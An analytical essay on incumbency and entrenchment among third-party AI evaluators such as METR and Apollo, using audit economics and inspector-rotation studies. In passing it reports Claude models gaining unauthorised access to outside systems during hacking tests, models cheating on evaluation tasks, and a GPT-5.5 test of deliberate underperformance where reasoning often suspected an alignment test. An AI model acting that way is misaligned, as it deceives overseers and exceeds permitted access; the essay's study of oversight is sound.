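METR is the only evaluator at the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. The French technology site Clubic reports that newer partners start with less access and less freedom to publish, until Anthropic has checked that they can keep a secret and have the necessary skills and resources. SecureBio, which reviewed an earlier report as a pilot, is at the lowest level while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic will consider giving it more access after this review.

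The probation is a reasonable precaution, since a careless evaluator could leak dangerous or valuable information. It also means that past work for Anthropic helps an evaluator get deeper work there, regardless of what the evaluator learned.

### What builds up, and how long it lasts

Nobody has measured how quickly an evaluator's knowledge goes out of date. The judgements in the table rest mainly on METR's record with Anthropic.

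| What builds up | Use with another developer | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished documents | Almost none, because they are confidential | Months |
| Measurements over time | High, if all developers' models take the same tests | Years as a baseline, though models outgrow the tasks |
| Skill in getting a model to show its abilities | High | Years for general skill, months for tricks that suit one model |
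| Tools fitted to the developer's systems | The design is portable, the fitting isn't | Until the developer changes its systems |
| Security approval | Good practices and certificates are portable, one developer's trust may not be | Years, unless something leaks |
| Knowing whom to ask | Little | Until people change jobs |

Documents go out of date fastest because Anthropic keeps changing both its models and its arguments. In 2025 it based its case on sabotage on three general claims about Opus 4, and in February 2026 on four about Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight claims, mainly about Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated AI research since the previous report. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three unreleased models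 finished training between July and October. METR's November review assessed the models of mid-July, so it was partly out of date when it appeared.

Old documents can also have gaps that nobody knows about. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during hacking tests that should have had no internet connection. One case, from January 2026, involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic had missed it in an earlier search and found it only in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. By then, METR had published two reviews of Opus 4.6.

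An incumbent that relied on its files from the spring would have carried this gap into its next review. The discovery came from preparing material for METR, which counts in favour of outside scrutiny, but a newcomer who asked for the same transcripts would presumably have prompted it too.

An old measurement becomes more useful once there is a new one to compare it with. While estimating time horizons, METR found 5 runs in which Opus 4.5 had cheated and 19 in which Opus 4.6 had. It warned that its infrastructure had differed between the two models and that it had not looked for cheating in identical ways. An evaluator therefore has to work to keep its measurements comparable. When METR expanded its task set and moved to new software, it retested models, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

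A rival could reconstruct much of such a series by testing older public models while the developer keeps them available, but it could not test early versions that the developer never released.

How much of its ability a model shows in a test depends heavily on the "harness", the software that gives it tools and memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better in long hacking exercises when the harness condensed earlier steps and kept the relevant context. An evaluator who didn't know this would underestimate the model. The amount of computing also matters. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a tenfold increase in tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) raised performance by up to 59%.

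OpenAI now gives evaluators guidance on how to get the strongest performance from its models. It also asks those who test capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own software for coding agents. A newcomer can therefore read some of what an incumbent learned from experience. Judgement, such as recognising when a model has cheated, is harder to write down. METR's first estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon was roughly 13 hours, but it fell to about 6 after human reviewers excluded successes achieved by cheating. Someone who has learned to spot cheating in one company's models can look for it in another's.

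Tools don't always transfer so well. In 2025 METR considered testing Anthropic's monitors with a dataset of misbehaviour it had already built. After consulting the company's researchers, it concluded that the dataset did not closely match the behaviour those monitors were meant to detect. The general approach to testing monitors transferred better. In March 2026 METR published the results of the three-week exercise at Anthropic, and in October it published the results of a three-week exercise at OpenAI, which one METR employee carried out with someone from Redwood Research. The similar length is only rough evidence, since the second test used an extra person, but no one has reported that changing developers required months of preparation.

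Security approval lasts longer because it doesn't depend on a particular model. METR can show any developer its SOC 2 Type I certificate, a standard attestation that an organisation has suitable security controls. It also gives new staff one-to-one confidentiality training, with mock questioning, and keeps a log of slips and near misses. A rival can copy these practices, but not METR's record of handling Anthropic's secrets for a year without a known leak.

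An evaluator's contacts at a developer are harder to observe. For the 2025 review, Anthropic asked on its internal chat for volunteers for METR to interview about the checklist, but METR had spoken to only one employee by the time it published. In autumn 2026, interviews with researchers were a regular part of the assessment. METR may have learned whom to ask, or Anthropic may have become more willing to make people available. An embedded evaluator can probably learn whom to ask much faster, since it can check with the person at the next desk.

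Security approval and contacts are among the most durable advantages in the table, but neither is evidence that an evaluator is good at judging whether a model is dangerous. The knowledge most specific to a model tends to stop being useful once that model is replaced.

### Barriers inside and between evaluators

Any one employee of an evaluator also knows less about a developer than the evaluator's long record with it suggests. METR has six levels of confidentiality, ranging from public information to information restricted to a single project. Only researchers who work on an evaluation can see what an unreleased model writes, and they refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even among themselves. For each evaluation, METR makes a secret copy of its testing code that only those researchers can open. Knowledge specific to one developer therefore stays with a few people,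 while METR shares its methods, tasks and infrastructure, which it can use with other developers, much more widely among its staff.

The confinement is only partial. During the 2025 review, METR was eventually able to share information about the draft report with the rest of its core staff, and the May 2026 review openly reused material from the March one. But the embedded team is more strictly separated. According to Clubic, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects have no access to the team's work.

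If all six embedded staff resigned, METR would keep its methods, its certificate and Anthropic's goodwill, but it would lose much of what the six had learned. A replacement team would have to rebuild much of that knowledge, as a rival's team would. The replacements' main advantage over the rival would be that Anthropic already trusted METR.

Confidentiality also limits what an evaluator can say about differences between developers. METR tells its staff not to comment on companies based on non-public information. For instance, they should avoid remarking, except in official communications, that no company has a model close to some level of ability. Someone who has seen inside four companies may notice that one lacks a safeguard the other three have, yet be unable to mention it outside an agreed publication. The Frontier Risk Report was such a publication for METR. Without one, an evaluator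 can use what it learned at other developers to ask better questions, but it cannot openly include that knowledge in its findings.

Developers have reasons to limit what evaluators learn. Anthropic withholds the architecture of its models because it fears leaks from evaluators that may also work for other companies. It says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when an assessment really needs them. METR's work for competitors therefore makes it a greater commercial risk as well as a better evaluator. Anthropic could presumably share more with an evaluator that worked for nobody else, but that evaluator would have no other company's models to compare with Claude and would depend on Anthropic for all its work.

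### Apollo Research and OpenAI

Apollo's work with OpenAI has so far relied less on the developer's documents, because Apollo mostly runs its own tests. For GPT-5.5, it tested whether the model would deliberately do worse when it understood that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove some of its abilities or block its release. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 still answered almost every question correctly. In 52% of these samples, however, the model's written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none of the comparison samples.

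Without access to the model's reasoning, Apollo could have reported only the reassuring half of this result. OpenAI says that Apollo and METR have used such access in its evaluations since GPT-5. OpenAI has an interest in looking generous, but the test itself shows why the access matters. OpenAI could grant the same access to another evaluator tomorrow. Learning to interpret the reasoning might take longer, although Apollo can practise this on several companies' models.

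Apollo had also tested an early version of Opus 4 for Anthropic. During the 2025 sabotage review, Anthropic allowed METR to talk to Apollo about what Apollo had observed. So even developer-specific knowledge can pass from one evaluator to another if the developer permits it.

Apollo's embedded assignment at OpenAI will probably give it more knowledge of this kind. To judge whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, Apollo needs to understand how OpenAI trains them, which it could not learn only by testing the finished models. It can reuse its general approach at Anthropic, but it will have to keep the details of OpenAI's training confidential.

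## When does that knowledge shut out rivals?

Apollo's knowledge of OpenAI's training will protect it from rivals only if replacing Apollo would cost OpenAI more than a rival's better work is worth. Economists have studied the same problem in financial audit, where a new auditor also has to learn the client's systems. Their models are mainly about fees, which matter much less in AI evaluation, but they help separate the costs that protect an incumbent from those that only make the work expensive.

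### DeAngelo's model

Audit firms sometimes bid less for a new client than the first year's work will cost them. In 1981 the accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo explained how this practice, "low-balling", could arise in a competitive market. Simunic and Stein (1986) summarise her argument in *On the economics of product differentiation in Auditing*. An auditor's costs fall as it learns about a client, so firms competing for the client pass those future savings on in their first bid. The winner recovers its first-year loss by charging more than its costs in later years.

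In the model, A is the yearly cost of auditing a client the auditor already knows, and K is the start-up cost, which a new auditor pays on top of A in its first year. S is the client's own cost of switching auditors, and r is the interest rate. In a simple version, all auditors are equally good, the client uses one at a time, and everyone expects the arrangement to continue indefinitely.

The incumbent can raise its yearly fee, F, until the client would be just as well off leaving. A client that leaves pays a newcomer's first-year bid, B, and also bears S. From the second year on, the newcomer is the incumbent and charges F as well, so only the first year differs. The highest fee the incumbent can charge is therefore:

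F = B + S

A newcomer loses A + K − B in its first year and makes F − A in every later year. At interest rate r, that later income is worth (F − A)/r today. Newcomers compete until the loss cancels the income:

A + K − B = (F − A)/r

Replacing B with F − S and solving for the incumbent's yearly margin gives:

F − A = (K + S)r/(1 + r)

Suppose A is 100, K is 40, S is 20 and r is 10%. The margin is 60 × 0.1/1.1, or about 5.5, so the incumbent charges about 105.5. A newcomer bids about 85.5 for the first year, which costs it 140, so it loses about 54.5. It then earns about 5.5 a year, which is worth about 54.5 at 10% interest.

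Competition alone pushes the bid that far below cost here, though such a bid can look like an attempt to drive out competitors. Every bidder expects the same later margin and has to give it up in the initial bid to win. Over the whole relationship, the winner earns only a normal return.

After the first year, though, the winning auditor has spent the 54.5 and gets it back only if the client stays. The client can therefore threaten to leave, which may make the auditor more willing to please it. DeAngelo argued that large firms would resist this pressure better, because a firm with many clients risks losing the others if they discover that it was lenient with one.

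All auditors in this version are equally good, so the client never has a reason to change. If a rival were better, switching would still involve a one-off cost of K + S, so the improvement would have to be worth at least (K + S)r/(1 + r) a year. This is 5.5, the same as the incumbent's margin. A rival whose work was worth 3 more each year would therefore stay out. The incumbent would be entrenched, because the rival would do the job better once started, but the client would be right not to switch.

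This is less reassuring when people other than the client benefit from the work. Suppose a rival evaluator's work is worth 8 more a year than the incumbent's, with 3 going to the developer and 5 to the public. Switching is worthwhile because the total gain exceeds the 5.5 needed to justify it. But a developer that considers only its own gain of 3 will keep the incumbent.

The small margin also depends on newcomers that can afford to lose money at first and expect to stay. A newcomer that expected only one engagement would have to ask for 140. Hiring it would cost the client another 20, so the incumbent could charge almost 160 and make nearly 60. A small evaluator with no reserves is in a similar position even if it hopes for later engagements.

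Simunic and Stein thought the model rather mechanical. The whole argument depends on a significant learning curve in auditing, and they objected that nobody had demonstrated one. If K were zero, the margin in the example would fall to 1.8, all of it from the client's reluctance to switch. The same doubt applies to AI evaluation, since the dates of METR's reviews of Anthropic don't show that the reviews got faster.

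### When knowledge goes stale

In DeAngelo's model, an auditor pays the start-up cost K once and keeps the benefit, but an AI evaluator has to relearn part of what it knew whenever the developer replaces its models, changes its arguments or rebuilds its tools.

Suppose a new model comes out each year and the incumbent has to spend three quarters of K again each time. Its yearly cost rises from 100 to 130, while a newcomer's first year still costs 140. The incumbent's lead from learning therefore falls from 40 to 10, and its margin falls to (10 + 20) × 0.1/1.1, or about 2.7. The table compares this with two other cases, in which the newcomer's first year also costs 140. All the numbers are invented.

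| Case | Incumbent's yearly cost | Incumbent's fee | Newcomer's first bid | Newcomer's first-year loss | Incumbent's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge lasts | 100 | 105.5 | 85.5 | 54.5 | 5.5 |
| Three quarters goes stale | 130 | 132.7 | 112.7 | 27.3 | 2.7 |
| All of it goes stale | 140 | 141.8 | 121.8 | 18.2 | 1.8 |
| Knowledge lasts, but r is 50% | 100 | 120 | 100 | 40 | 20 |

When knowledge goes stale, newcomers can compete more easily, but the work gets more expensive for everyone. In the second row, the fee rises by about 27 even though the margin halves, so a high fee is poor evidence of entrenchment.

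Two thirds of the margin in the second row comes from S. An incumbent may therefore keep its place mainly because the developer doesn't want to screen new people and explain its systems again.

The last row shows the effect of impatience. A high interest rate can represent an evaluator that cannot borrow, or one that doubts the developer will invite it back. Either evaluator would give later benefits less weight and so bid less aggressively, which lets the incumbent earn nearly four times the original margin even though it knows no more than before.

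### Bidding against someone who knows more

In DeAngelo's model, everybody knows what the work will cost. *Competitive bidding and proprietary information* (Engelbrecht-Wiggans, Milgrom and Weber, 1983) studies auctions in which one bidder knows more than the others. *Audit Retendering and Mandatory Auditor Rotation* (2019) applies that reasoning to a company that puts its audit out to tender and lets the incumbent bid.

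Suppose an evaluation costs any evaluator 100 if the developer's records are in good order and 160 if they are a mess, and the two cases are equally likely. Only the incumbent knows which state the records are in, while a newcomer knows only that the average cost is 130.

If the newcomer always bid 130, the incumbent would bid slightly less on easy jobs and let the newcomer win the hard ones. The newcomer would win only hard jobs, which cost it 160, and lose 30 on each. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the less informed bidder wins mainly when it has underestimated the work.

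The newcomer can protect itself by bidding cautiously and unpredictably. In the equilibrium of the audit model, it bids between 130 and 160, and half the time it bids exactly 160. The incumbent bids 160 when the job is hard and varies its bid when the job is easy. With these numbers, and with the incumbent winning any tie, the newcomer wins half of the hard jobs and a quarter of the easy ones. The newcomer breaks even on average, while the incumbent earns an average profit of 30 on easy jobs.

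The newcomer still wins three tenders in eight, so the incumbent's superior information doesn't shut it out completely. But two thirds of the jobs it wins are hard ones, so a developer that judged newcomers by how smoothly their first engagement went might wrongly conclude that they were worse evaluators.

The incumbent's profit here gives the client less leverage than the margin in DeAngelo's model. The client can't see how risky its own audit is and accepts the lowest bid, so according to *Audit Retendering and Mandatory Auditor Rotation* it can't credibly threaten to take the profit away to get a favourable opinion. This probably applies less to AI, because a developer knows roughly how messy its records are and usually negotiates with an evaluator directly.

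For an AI evaluator, the hidden difficulties might be how many weeks it takes to get logs, how few staff will answer questions, or how much of the final report the developer will want to cut. Rivals can learn something about all three at Anthropic from METR's published accounts of its reviews. A newcomer can also learn by starting with a small job. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI, with a fuller assessment to follow, should let it find out how hard the work is before it commits more staff.

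### When the buyer favours one side

A buyer that expects to hire again might reasonably turn down the best current offer. In *Repeated Auctions of Incentive Contracts, Investment and Bidding Parity*, Laffont and Tirole (1987; journal version 1988) asked when a regulator should favour or handicap the incumbent in a second round. Their answer depends largely on what the incumbent invests in during the first round.

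Some of an evaluator's investments pass to its successor. For example, an evaluator might document a developer's testing systems so well that the next one can use them on the first day. An incumbent that expects to lose the work has little reason to make such an investment, so the buyer may want to favor it over rivals when choosing the next evaluator. Portable knowledge, by contrast, leaves with the evaluator.

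Other investments are useful only to the incumbent, and these can be a reason to favour the rival. Suppose the incumbent can do the next job for 100 and a rival for 110. If the buyer compares bids fairly, the incumbent can bid almost 110 and win. If the buyer adds 5 to the incumbent's bid before comparing, the incumbent must bid less than 105 to win. Because the buyer doesn't know either side's true costs, this handicap can sometimes lead it to choose the supplier with higher costs.

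A supplier may be tempted to slack in the first round so that it looks less efficient than it is and gets easier terms. But a supplier that learns on the job also learns less when it slacks, and it loses more from this if it expects to stay. Favouring the incumbent therefore makes it work harder early on, which can outweigh the case for a handicap.

Laffont and Tirole were fairly pessimistic about replacing suppliers when the investments are large. Replacement works best when the newcomer can take over what the incumbent built, but in those cases the buyer should favour the incumbent so that it gets built at all. The problem is smaller if the buyer can observe the investment, and in their model the buyer should then treat the incumbent and the newcomer equally. A developer could, for instance, pay an evaluator separately for good documentation and choose freely next time.

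The buyer in the model is a regulator that wants the best result for society and can commit to its rules in advance. An AI developer may favour an evaluator because it likes the findings, and nothing in the model justifies that. The argument therefore applies better to a public authority that selects evaluators than to a developer that selects its own.

In the late 1970s, US agencies that used computers complained that the General Services Administration, which oversaw their purchases, ignored the cost of converting to a different supplier's machines. Cabral and Greenstein (1989) analysed the trade-off in *Switching Costs and Bidding Parity in Government Procurement of Computer Systems*. A buyer that ignores conversion costs will sometimes switch suppliers when it isn't worthwhile, but it also forces the incumbent to bid more competitively. They did not think the agencies' arguments justified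 counting the costs.

In a single tender with the earlier numbers, a buyer that counts S lets the incumbent charge up to 160. A buyer that has promised to ignore S can get the price down to 140. The promise costs the buyer money if a rival bids 139, because the buyer saves 1 on the fee but spends 20 on switching.

### What audit fees show

In the simple version of DeAngelo's model, a client that changes auditor pays 85.5 instead of 105.5, a discount of 19%, and then pays 105.5 again a year later. Researchers have looked for this pattern by comparing companies that recently changed auditor with companies that didn't.

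Simon and Francis (1988) found in US data that audit fees fell after a company changed auditors and later recovered. Gregory and Collier (1996), in *Audit Fees And Auditor Change*, looked for the same pattern in Europe and found evidence of it by comparing British companies' audit fees for 1991. Most later studies have also found first-year discounts, though the method has critics.

In the early 2010s, the UK Competition Commission investigated the audit market and examined 55 cases in which a large listed company changed auditor. According to International Accounting Bulletin, one possible explanation for the results was that incumbents had been charging too much, the tender revealed the competitive price, and the new auditor then raised its fee to the old level over two or three years. In 29 tenders that the incumbent won, the median fee rose by 2% in the following year. The sample is small,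 but the threat of competition alone doesn't seem to have made these audits cheaper.

Fees recover more slowly than the simplest version of the model predicts, in which the new auditor raises its fee as soon as the first year is over. Perhaps auditors and clients agree on fees for several years at a time, or clients would resent a sudden increase.

A discount doesn't prove that the auditor bid below cost, because outsiders see the fee but not the cost. A lower first-year fee might also come from a more efficient auditor or a less thorough audit. And in DeAngelo's model, the discount equals the client's switching cost, S, whatever the value of K, so researchers couldn't use even a perfect measurement of the discount to estimate how much an auditor learns.

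### How much a change costs the client

More direct evidence on S comes from the UK Competition Commission's *Evidence on switching costs (and implications for barriers to entry)*. Several finance directors and audit committee chairs said choosing a new auditor was fairly easy, but teaching it about the company was the real burden. At one company, the largest cost was answering the new auditor's questions in its first year. One audit committee chair, a former audit firm partner, called first-year audits "scary" because the auditors know so little about the company.

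Most of the 33 large companies in the survey that had changed auditor in the previous five years reported no material effect on their internal costs. About 15% reported an increase, and another 15% reported lower costs after the first year. The 33 companies had chosen to switch, so they may have expected less trouble than others. About a quarter of the large companies that had not held a tender mentioned cost and disruption as a reason.

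Incumbents have an interest in making switching sound difficult. In its internal pricing guidance, Ernst & Young advised staff to highlight how much of a client's time a tender would take if the client was considering one. BDO, a smaller competitor, told the Commission that people could overstate switching costs. A developer should allow for the same bias when its incumbent evaluator tells it how long a newcomer would take to catch up.

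Timing also mattered. Companies could change auditor only at certain points in the reporting year, and several avoided changing during a merger or reorganisation, when managers had no time to spare. An AI developer is busiest just before it releases a model, which is often when it wants an outside evaluation. If it starts looking for an evaluator only then, it could rule out a newcomer that needs even a modest amount of time to get started.

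One finance director didn't mind the extra work, because a new auditor would scrutinise the accounts thoroughly. Some of the work that the models count as a cost may therefore be useful. When a newcomer asks a developer to explain an assumption that the incumbent accepted years ago, the explanation takes staff time but may also reveal a mistake.

### Incumbency in federal computer buying

The most detailed numbers on incumbency come from a very different market, US federal purchasing of mainframe computers. *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent (Measurable) Advantages in Federal Computer Procurement* (Greenstein, 1990), a working paper that became a journal article in 1993, studied how agencies chose these computers from 1972 to 1983. It covered 559 purchases, or 613 including those connected with two manufacturers that had left the business. To make incumbency easy to identify, it included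 only offices that had previously had systems from one manufacturer or none.

Greenstein estimated how a vendor's history with an office affected its chance of winning, after accounting for the office's needs and the vendor's range of products. In the basic estimates, having already supplied the office with a system multiplied a vendor's odds of winning by between five and six. The amount of equipment the office had bought from the vendor made little consistent difference.

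This doesn't show that offices were locked in. Greenstein pointed out that an office may return to a vendor because conversion is expensive or because that vendor suits it best, and both produce the same pattern of repeat purchases.

IBM's history helps tell the two apart. Its older machines, such as the 1400 series, were not very compatible with the 360 and 370 families that followed. Offices with only these older machines faced a difficult conversion even if they stayed with IBM, and IBM did no better there than if it had never supplied them. A 360 or 370 already on site made IBM's odds about ten times higher than at other offices with IBM systems, and IBM then did roughly as well as other incumbents.

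This is probably the closest existing test of what happens when an incumbent's earlier work stops being useful, and the result fits the model of stale knowledge. The comparison with AI evaluation is loose, because an out-of-date document is easier to work around than software that won't run. Offices that already had newer IBM machines may also have had needs that IBM was best at meeting. Still, if loyalty alone had brought customers back, the age of the equipment should have mattered much less.

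Greenstein thought the weak effect of past spending could fit switching costs that arise only once, such as training staff on a new operating system. If AI evaluation works similarly, an evaluator gets most of its advantage from its first engagement with a developer and little from its fifth. METR's five reviews of Anthropic would then be less of a barrier to a rival than they look, but an evaluator that had never worked with Anthropic would still be at a real disadvantage to one that had done so once.

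Incumbency may also matter before any bidding starts. *Sole-Sourcing versus Competitive Bidding* (Greenstein, 1995) found that extensive experience with an incumbent vendor helped explain why agencies sometimes bought from one vendor without a competition. AI developers mostly arrange evaluations privately, so a rival may never learn of an engagement it could have competed for.

### Where the models fit AI evaluation

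A newcomer can't undercut an incumbent that charges nothing, as METR does. But it can accept worse terms, such as less access or a developer's right to approve publication, and hope for better ones later. SecureBio's early arrangement with Anthropic somewhat resembles this, though there is no evidence that evaluators compete by offering to give up their freedom to publish.

If evaluators won work by agreeing to say less, the consequences would be worse than those of low bids in financial audit. An audit firm that bids too low loses its own money, but much of the harm from an evaluator's silence would fall on the public.

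An unpaid evaluator benefits from incumbency through access and reputation. Seeing more of a developer's systems leads to better findings, which attract staff and donors. Unlike a paid auditor's profit margin on one client, this reputation is useful with every developer. An evaluator that lost its place at Anthropic would keep most of its reputation, so losing any single developer may hurt it less than losing a similarly important client would hurt a paid auditor.

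A newcomer that takes no fee still needs a donor to pay K. The donor must fund several weeks of learning before there are any findings, without knowing whether the developer will invite the evaluator back. This puts the donor in much the same position as the impatient bidder in the last row of the table. METR's larger reserves give it an advantage here that doesn't depend on what it knows about a particular developer.

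The client in DeAngelo's model also has one auditor at a time, whereas OpenAI has four embedded assessors. A developer can bring in a newcomer alongside the incumbent. If their subjects overlap, either can take over from the other cheaply once the newcomer has learned how the developer works. With the original numbers, preparing a second evaluator costs 60, and eliminating a margin of 5.5 a year from then on is worth exactly 60, so the saving would at best cover the cost, before counting any duplicated work. A developer would therefore need another reason to pay for a second evaluator, such as wanting a second opinion.

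The models also treat all newcomers alike, but an evaluator may bring something useful from elsewhere, as METR did with its checklist from OpenAI. If such an evaluator needs 15 to get started with a new developer and a complete outsider needs 40, the incumbent's margin falls from 5.5 to about 3.2, because it has to compete with the best-placed rival.

This could leave the same few evaluators doing nearly all the work, even if no developer depends on any one of them. METR could replace Apollo at OpenAI, and Apollo could replace METR at Anthropic, while a capable group that had never worked with a frontier developer got neither job. That group would be shut out because it had no experience inside any frontier developer, and opening up one developer's files would only partly help.

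### Where entrenchment is most likely

Entrenchment is least likely in ordinary capability testing, because a newcomer needs little beyond access to the model and can practise on public models from several companies. Developers can also send the same model to several testers, compare their results and drop one without losing much. The main exception is when only one organisation has built a particular test. A developer might keep using that organisation for its test, which is a reason to call it a specialist rather than an entrenched incumbent.

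The risk of shutting out rivals is higher when the evaluator's work is embedded in the developer's training and monitoring. A newcomer has to pass security screening, learn internal tools and find the right people, while an incumbent keeps much of that access and knowledge when the developer releases a new model. The most useful evidence is confidential, so a rival can't prepare for the job from outside. If the developer also has only one evaluator on the subject, and rivals can't finance a long first engagement, all the conditions that protect an incumbent are present.

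Incident investigations are a harder case. The knowledge an investigator needs is often new to everyone, since nobody has studied that failure before, but the developer needs someone within days and has no time to screen an unfamiliar group. METR's expertise made it an obvious choice to investigate the Hugging Face attack, but it had also worked with OpenAI for years. An equally skilled group that first had to negotiate a confidentiality agreement could have arrived too late to be useful.

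## Do auditors who keep a client become less strict, and does rotation help?

A long relationship with a developer helps an evaluator start work quickly, but it might also make the evaluator less strict. Nobody has enough data yet to test this on AI evaluators. Accounting researchers have debated the question for decades, because they can easily look up how long an auditor has worked with the same client, known as its tenure. Others have studied factory inspectors and credit rating agencies.

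One hypothesis is that auditors learn where to look as they spend more years with a client. If so, audits should be weakest in the first few years, and clients that have kept their auditor for a long time should have fewer failures that come to light later. The rival hypothesis is that auditors become less rigorous over time because they come to trust the managers, want to keep the client, or keep checking whatever they checked last year. Later audits should then miss or excuse more problems, and a new auditor should find problems that the old one had passed.

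An auditor that keeps a client could become both better at finding faults and more lenient about reporting them. Suppose a company's accounts contain ten faults every year. A new auditor finds five and reports them all. Five years later it finds eight but leaves three out of its report as a favour to the client. It still reports five, so anyone who counted reported faults would conclude that tenure had made no difference.

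A fall in the count of faults would also be ambiguous, because the company might have fixed some of them. The most informative studies therefore compare an auditor's verdict with what later happened to the client.

### What company accounts show

Most studies of financial audit favour long tenure. *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports* (Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds, 2002) compared clients of the six largest US audit firms, matched by industry and size. Companies that had kept their auditor for two or three years had worse financial reports than those that had kept theirs for four to eight. Reports were no worse after nine years or more than after four to eight.

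The researchers could not observe the quality of a report directly, so they used two proxies. The usual proxy in this field is based on accruals, the entries for income and costs that a company records at a different time from the cash payment. Managers have some freedom over these entries, so researchers take unusually large accruals as a sign of profit manipulation if nothing about the business explains them.

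According to *The Effects of Auditor Tenure on Fraud and Its Detection*, Myers, Myers and Omer (2003) also found fewer unexplained accruals at companies with longer auditor tenure. Other work links long tenure to more "going concern" opinions, in which the auditor warns that the client may not survive. Managers dislike these warnings, so we would expect a captured auditor to give fewer of them.

Carcello and Nagy (2004) found that outright fraud was more likely in an auditor's first three years with a client, and found no evidence that it became more likely with long tenure.

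These results fit the learning hypothesis well for the first few years but are less informative about later ones. Johnson and colleagues put all relationships of nine or more years in one group, so a relationship of ten years counts the same as one of forty. An auditor that keeps learning while becoming more lenient could also produce the flat result they found.

### Why clients that stay are different

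A more serious problem is that nobody assigns auditors to companies at random. An auditor may drop a client whose accounts look risky, and a company planning something dishonest may dismiss an auditor that objects. Either way, the company has a new auditor and bad accounts, but the change of auditor didn't cause the bad accounts. Matching companies by size and industry doesn't solve this, because two retailers of the same size may not have equally honest managers.

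Selection can also make long tenure seem more harmful than it is, because a company with something to hide has good reason to keep an auditor that doesn't look very hard.

The bias could be large because American companies rarely changed auditor by choice, so those that did were probably unusual. According to *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), a study by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, only about 3% of companies had historically changed auditor each year. Companies in the Fortune 1000, the largest in the US by revenue, had kept their auditor for an average of 22 years, and about a tenth had kept the same firm for more than 50.

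A better comparison would use companies that had to change auditors. When GAO surveyed the Fortune 1000, about 20% had used their auditor for less than three years, mainly because Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest audit firms, had collapsed after the Enron scandal. Andersen's clients needed a new auditor whether or not their own accounts were in order. But they changed just as investors and regulators became much more suspicious of all companies' accounts, so an improvement after the change might have had little to do with the new auditor.

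Italy has required companies to rotate audit firms since 1975, so neither the company nor the auditor can choose to continue past the legal limit. *The Effects of Auditor Tenure on Fraud and Its Detection* cites a 2015 study by Cameran, Francis, Marra and Pettinicchio, which found that the quality of Italian companies' reported earnings improved as tenure lengthened. This is stronger evidence than the American comparisons that auditors learn about a client over time. It also counts against the Italian rule, because the rule removes auditors when they have become most useful.

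### Inspectors who come back

Research on inspections suggests the opposite. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company carried out all the audits between 2004 and 2009, checking whether suppliers followed the codes of conduct of the brands they supplied. Violations included child labour, unpaid wages and blocked emergency exits.

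Audit teams that included someone who had been to the factory before reported 4% fewer violations. The average audit found 6.5 violations. The effect is small, about half the size of the drop when the supplier paid for the audit instead of the brand.

The researchers dealt with selection better than most accounting studies can. They compared each factory with itself over time, so lasting differences between good and bad factories could not explain the result. They also allowed for improvement between audits. A factory's second audit found nearly one violation fewer than its first, and its fourth found 2.8 fewer, whoever carried them out. The 4% is in addition to this decline. Managers at the auditing company said they assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader on each team, so they were probably not sending familiar auditors to the better-run factories.

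General experience had the opposite effect. Teams with more years at the auditing company reported more violations, though each additional year added fewer. Each extra training course added about 0.14 reported violations, so two courses roughly offset the drop associated with sending someone who had been to the factory before. This portable knowledge made the auditors stricter or more perceptive.

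Short and colleagues could not tell why returning auditors reported less. The auditors might have become friendly with the managers, or they might have rechecked what they had noticed last time and missed other problems. Some may also have learned which violations mattered and stopped reporting trivial ones, which could have made their shorter reports better.

Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, examined whether American medical-device factories had to recall products after Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections. Ball told Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study* that a fall in violations may simply mean that conditions have improved, whereas recalls are hard to manipulate.

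The data covered seven years, 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls. Inspection results predicted recalls reliably when the investigator was new to the factory, but became unreliable as the same investigator returned. Whatever the inspection concluded, the risk of a recall was also 21% higher after an investigator's second visit than after the first, and 57% higher after the third.

In the appendix, Ball and colleagues found that the result of a factory's previous inspection made no real difference to how much experience the investigator had with the site. This suggests that the FDA was not sending the same person back to factories because they were already in trouble. Investigators had more experience at factories whose devices needed the most demanding type of approval. The main analysis controlled for the type of device, but perhaps not for every difference between those factories and the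 rest.

Returning investigators were also about as likely as new ones to recommend official action, the most serious result, so they didn't obviously go easy on the plants. Siemsen suggested that familiarity may let the plant relax its standards. A manager who knows what an investigator always checks can keep that in order and neglect everything else.

The order of visits also seems to matter. In 73% of repeat visits, the same investigator had done the factory's previous inspection, and experience from these consecutive visits was associated with more recalls. An investigator's earlier experience was associated with fewer recalls when someone else had inspected the factory in between, a result based on 423 inspections. This suggests that an investigator's knowledge of a site can help, provided that another person inspects it too.

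The larger numbers are somewhat uncertain because only 171 inspections in the data were an investigator's third visit to a site. Recalls are also an imperfect measure, because companies start most of them, and a careful company may recall a product that a careless one would leave on the market. According to DOTmed (2017), the researchers estimated from the pattern in the data that rotating investigators could prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%, but the FDA had not tried it.

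The accounting and inspection results conflict less than they seem to, because most of the accounting studies measured how long an audit firm had kept a client, while the inspection studies followed individuals. A firm can replace its staff many times in 22 years, so it may keep getting better at auditing a client while any one person who stays too long gets worse.

### When the client does the learning

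Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Like AI evaluators, they see companies' confidential information and assess the same companies repeatedly. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, studied 1,263 American companies that Standard & Poor's rated between 1986 and 2005.

Companies that had been with the agency for 11 years were rated, on average, 0.61 notches (steps on the rating scale) higher than otherwise similar companies in their first year with it. The higher ratings could be justified, since companies that last 11 years may be safer, or the agency may have privately learned something reassuring about them.

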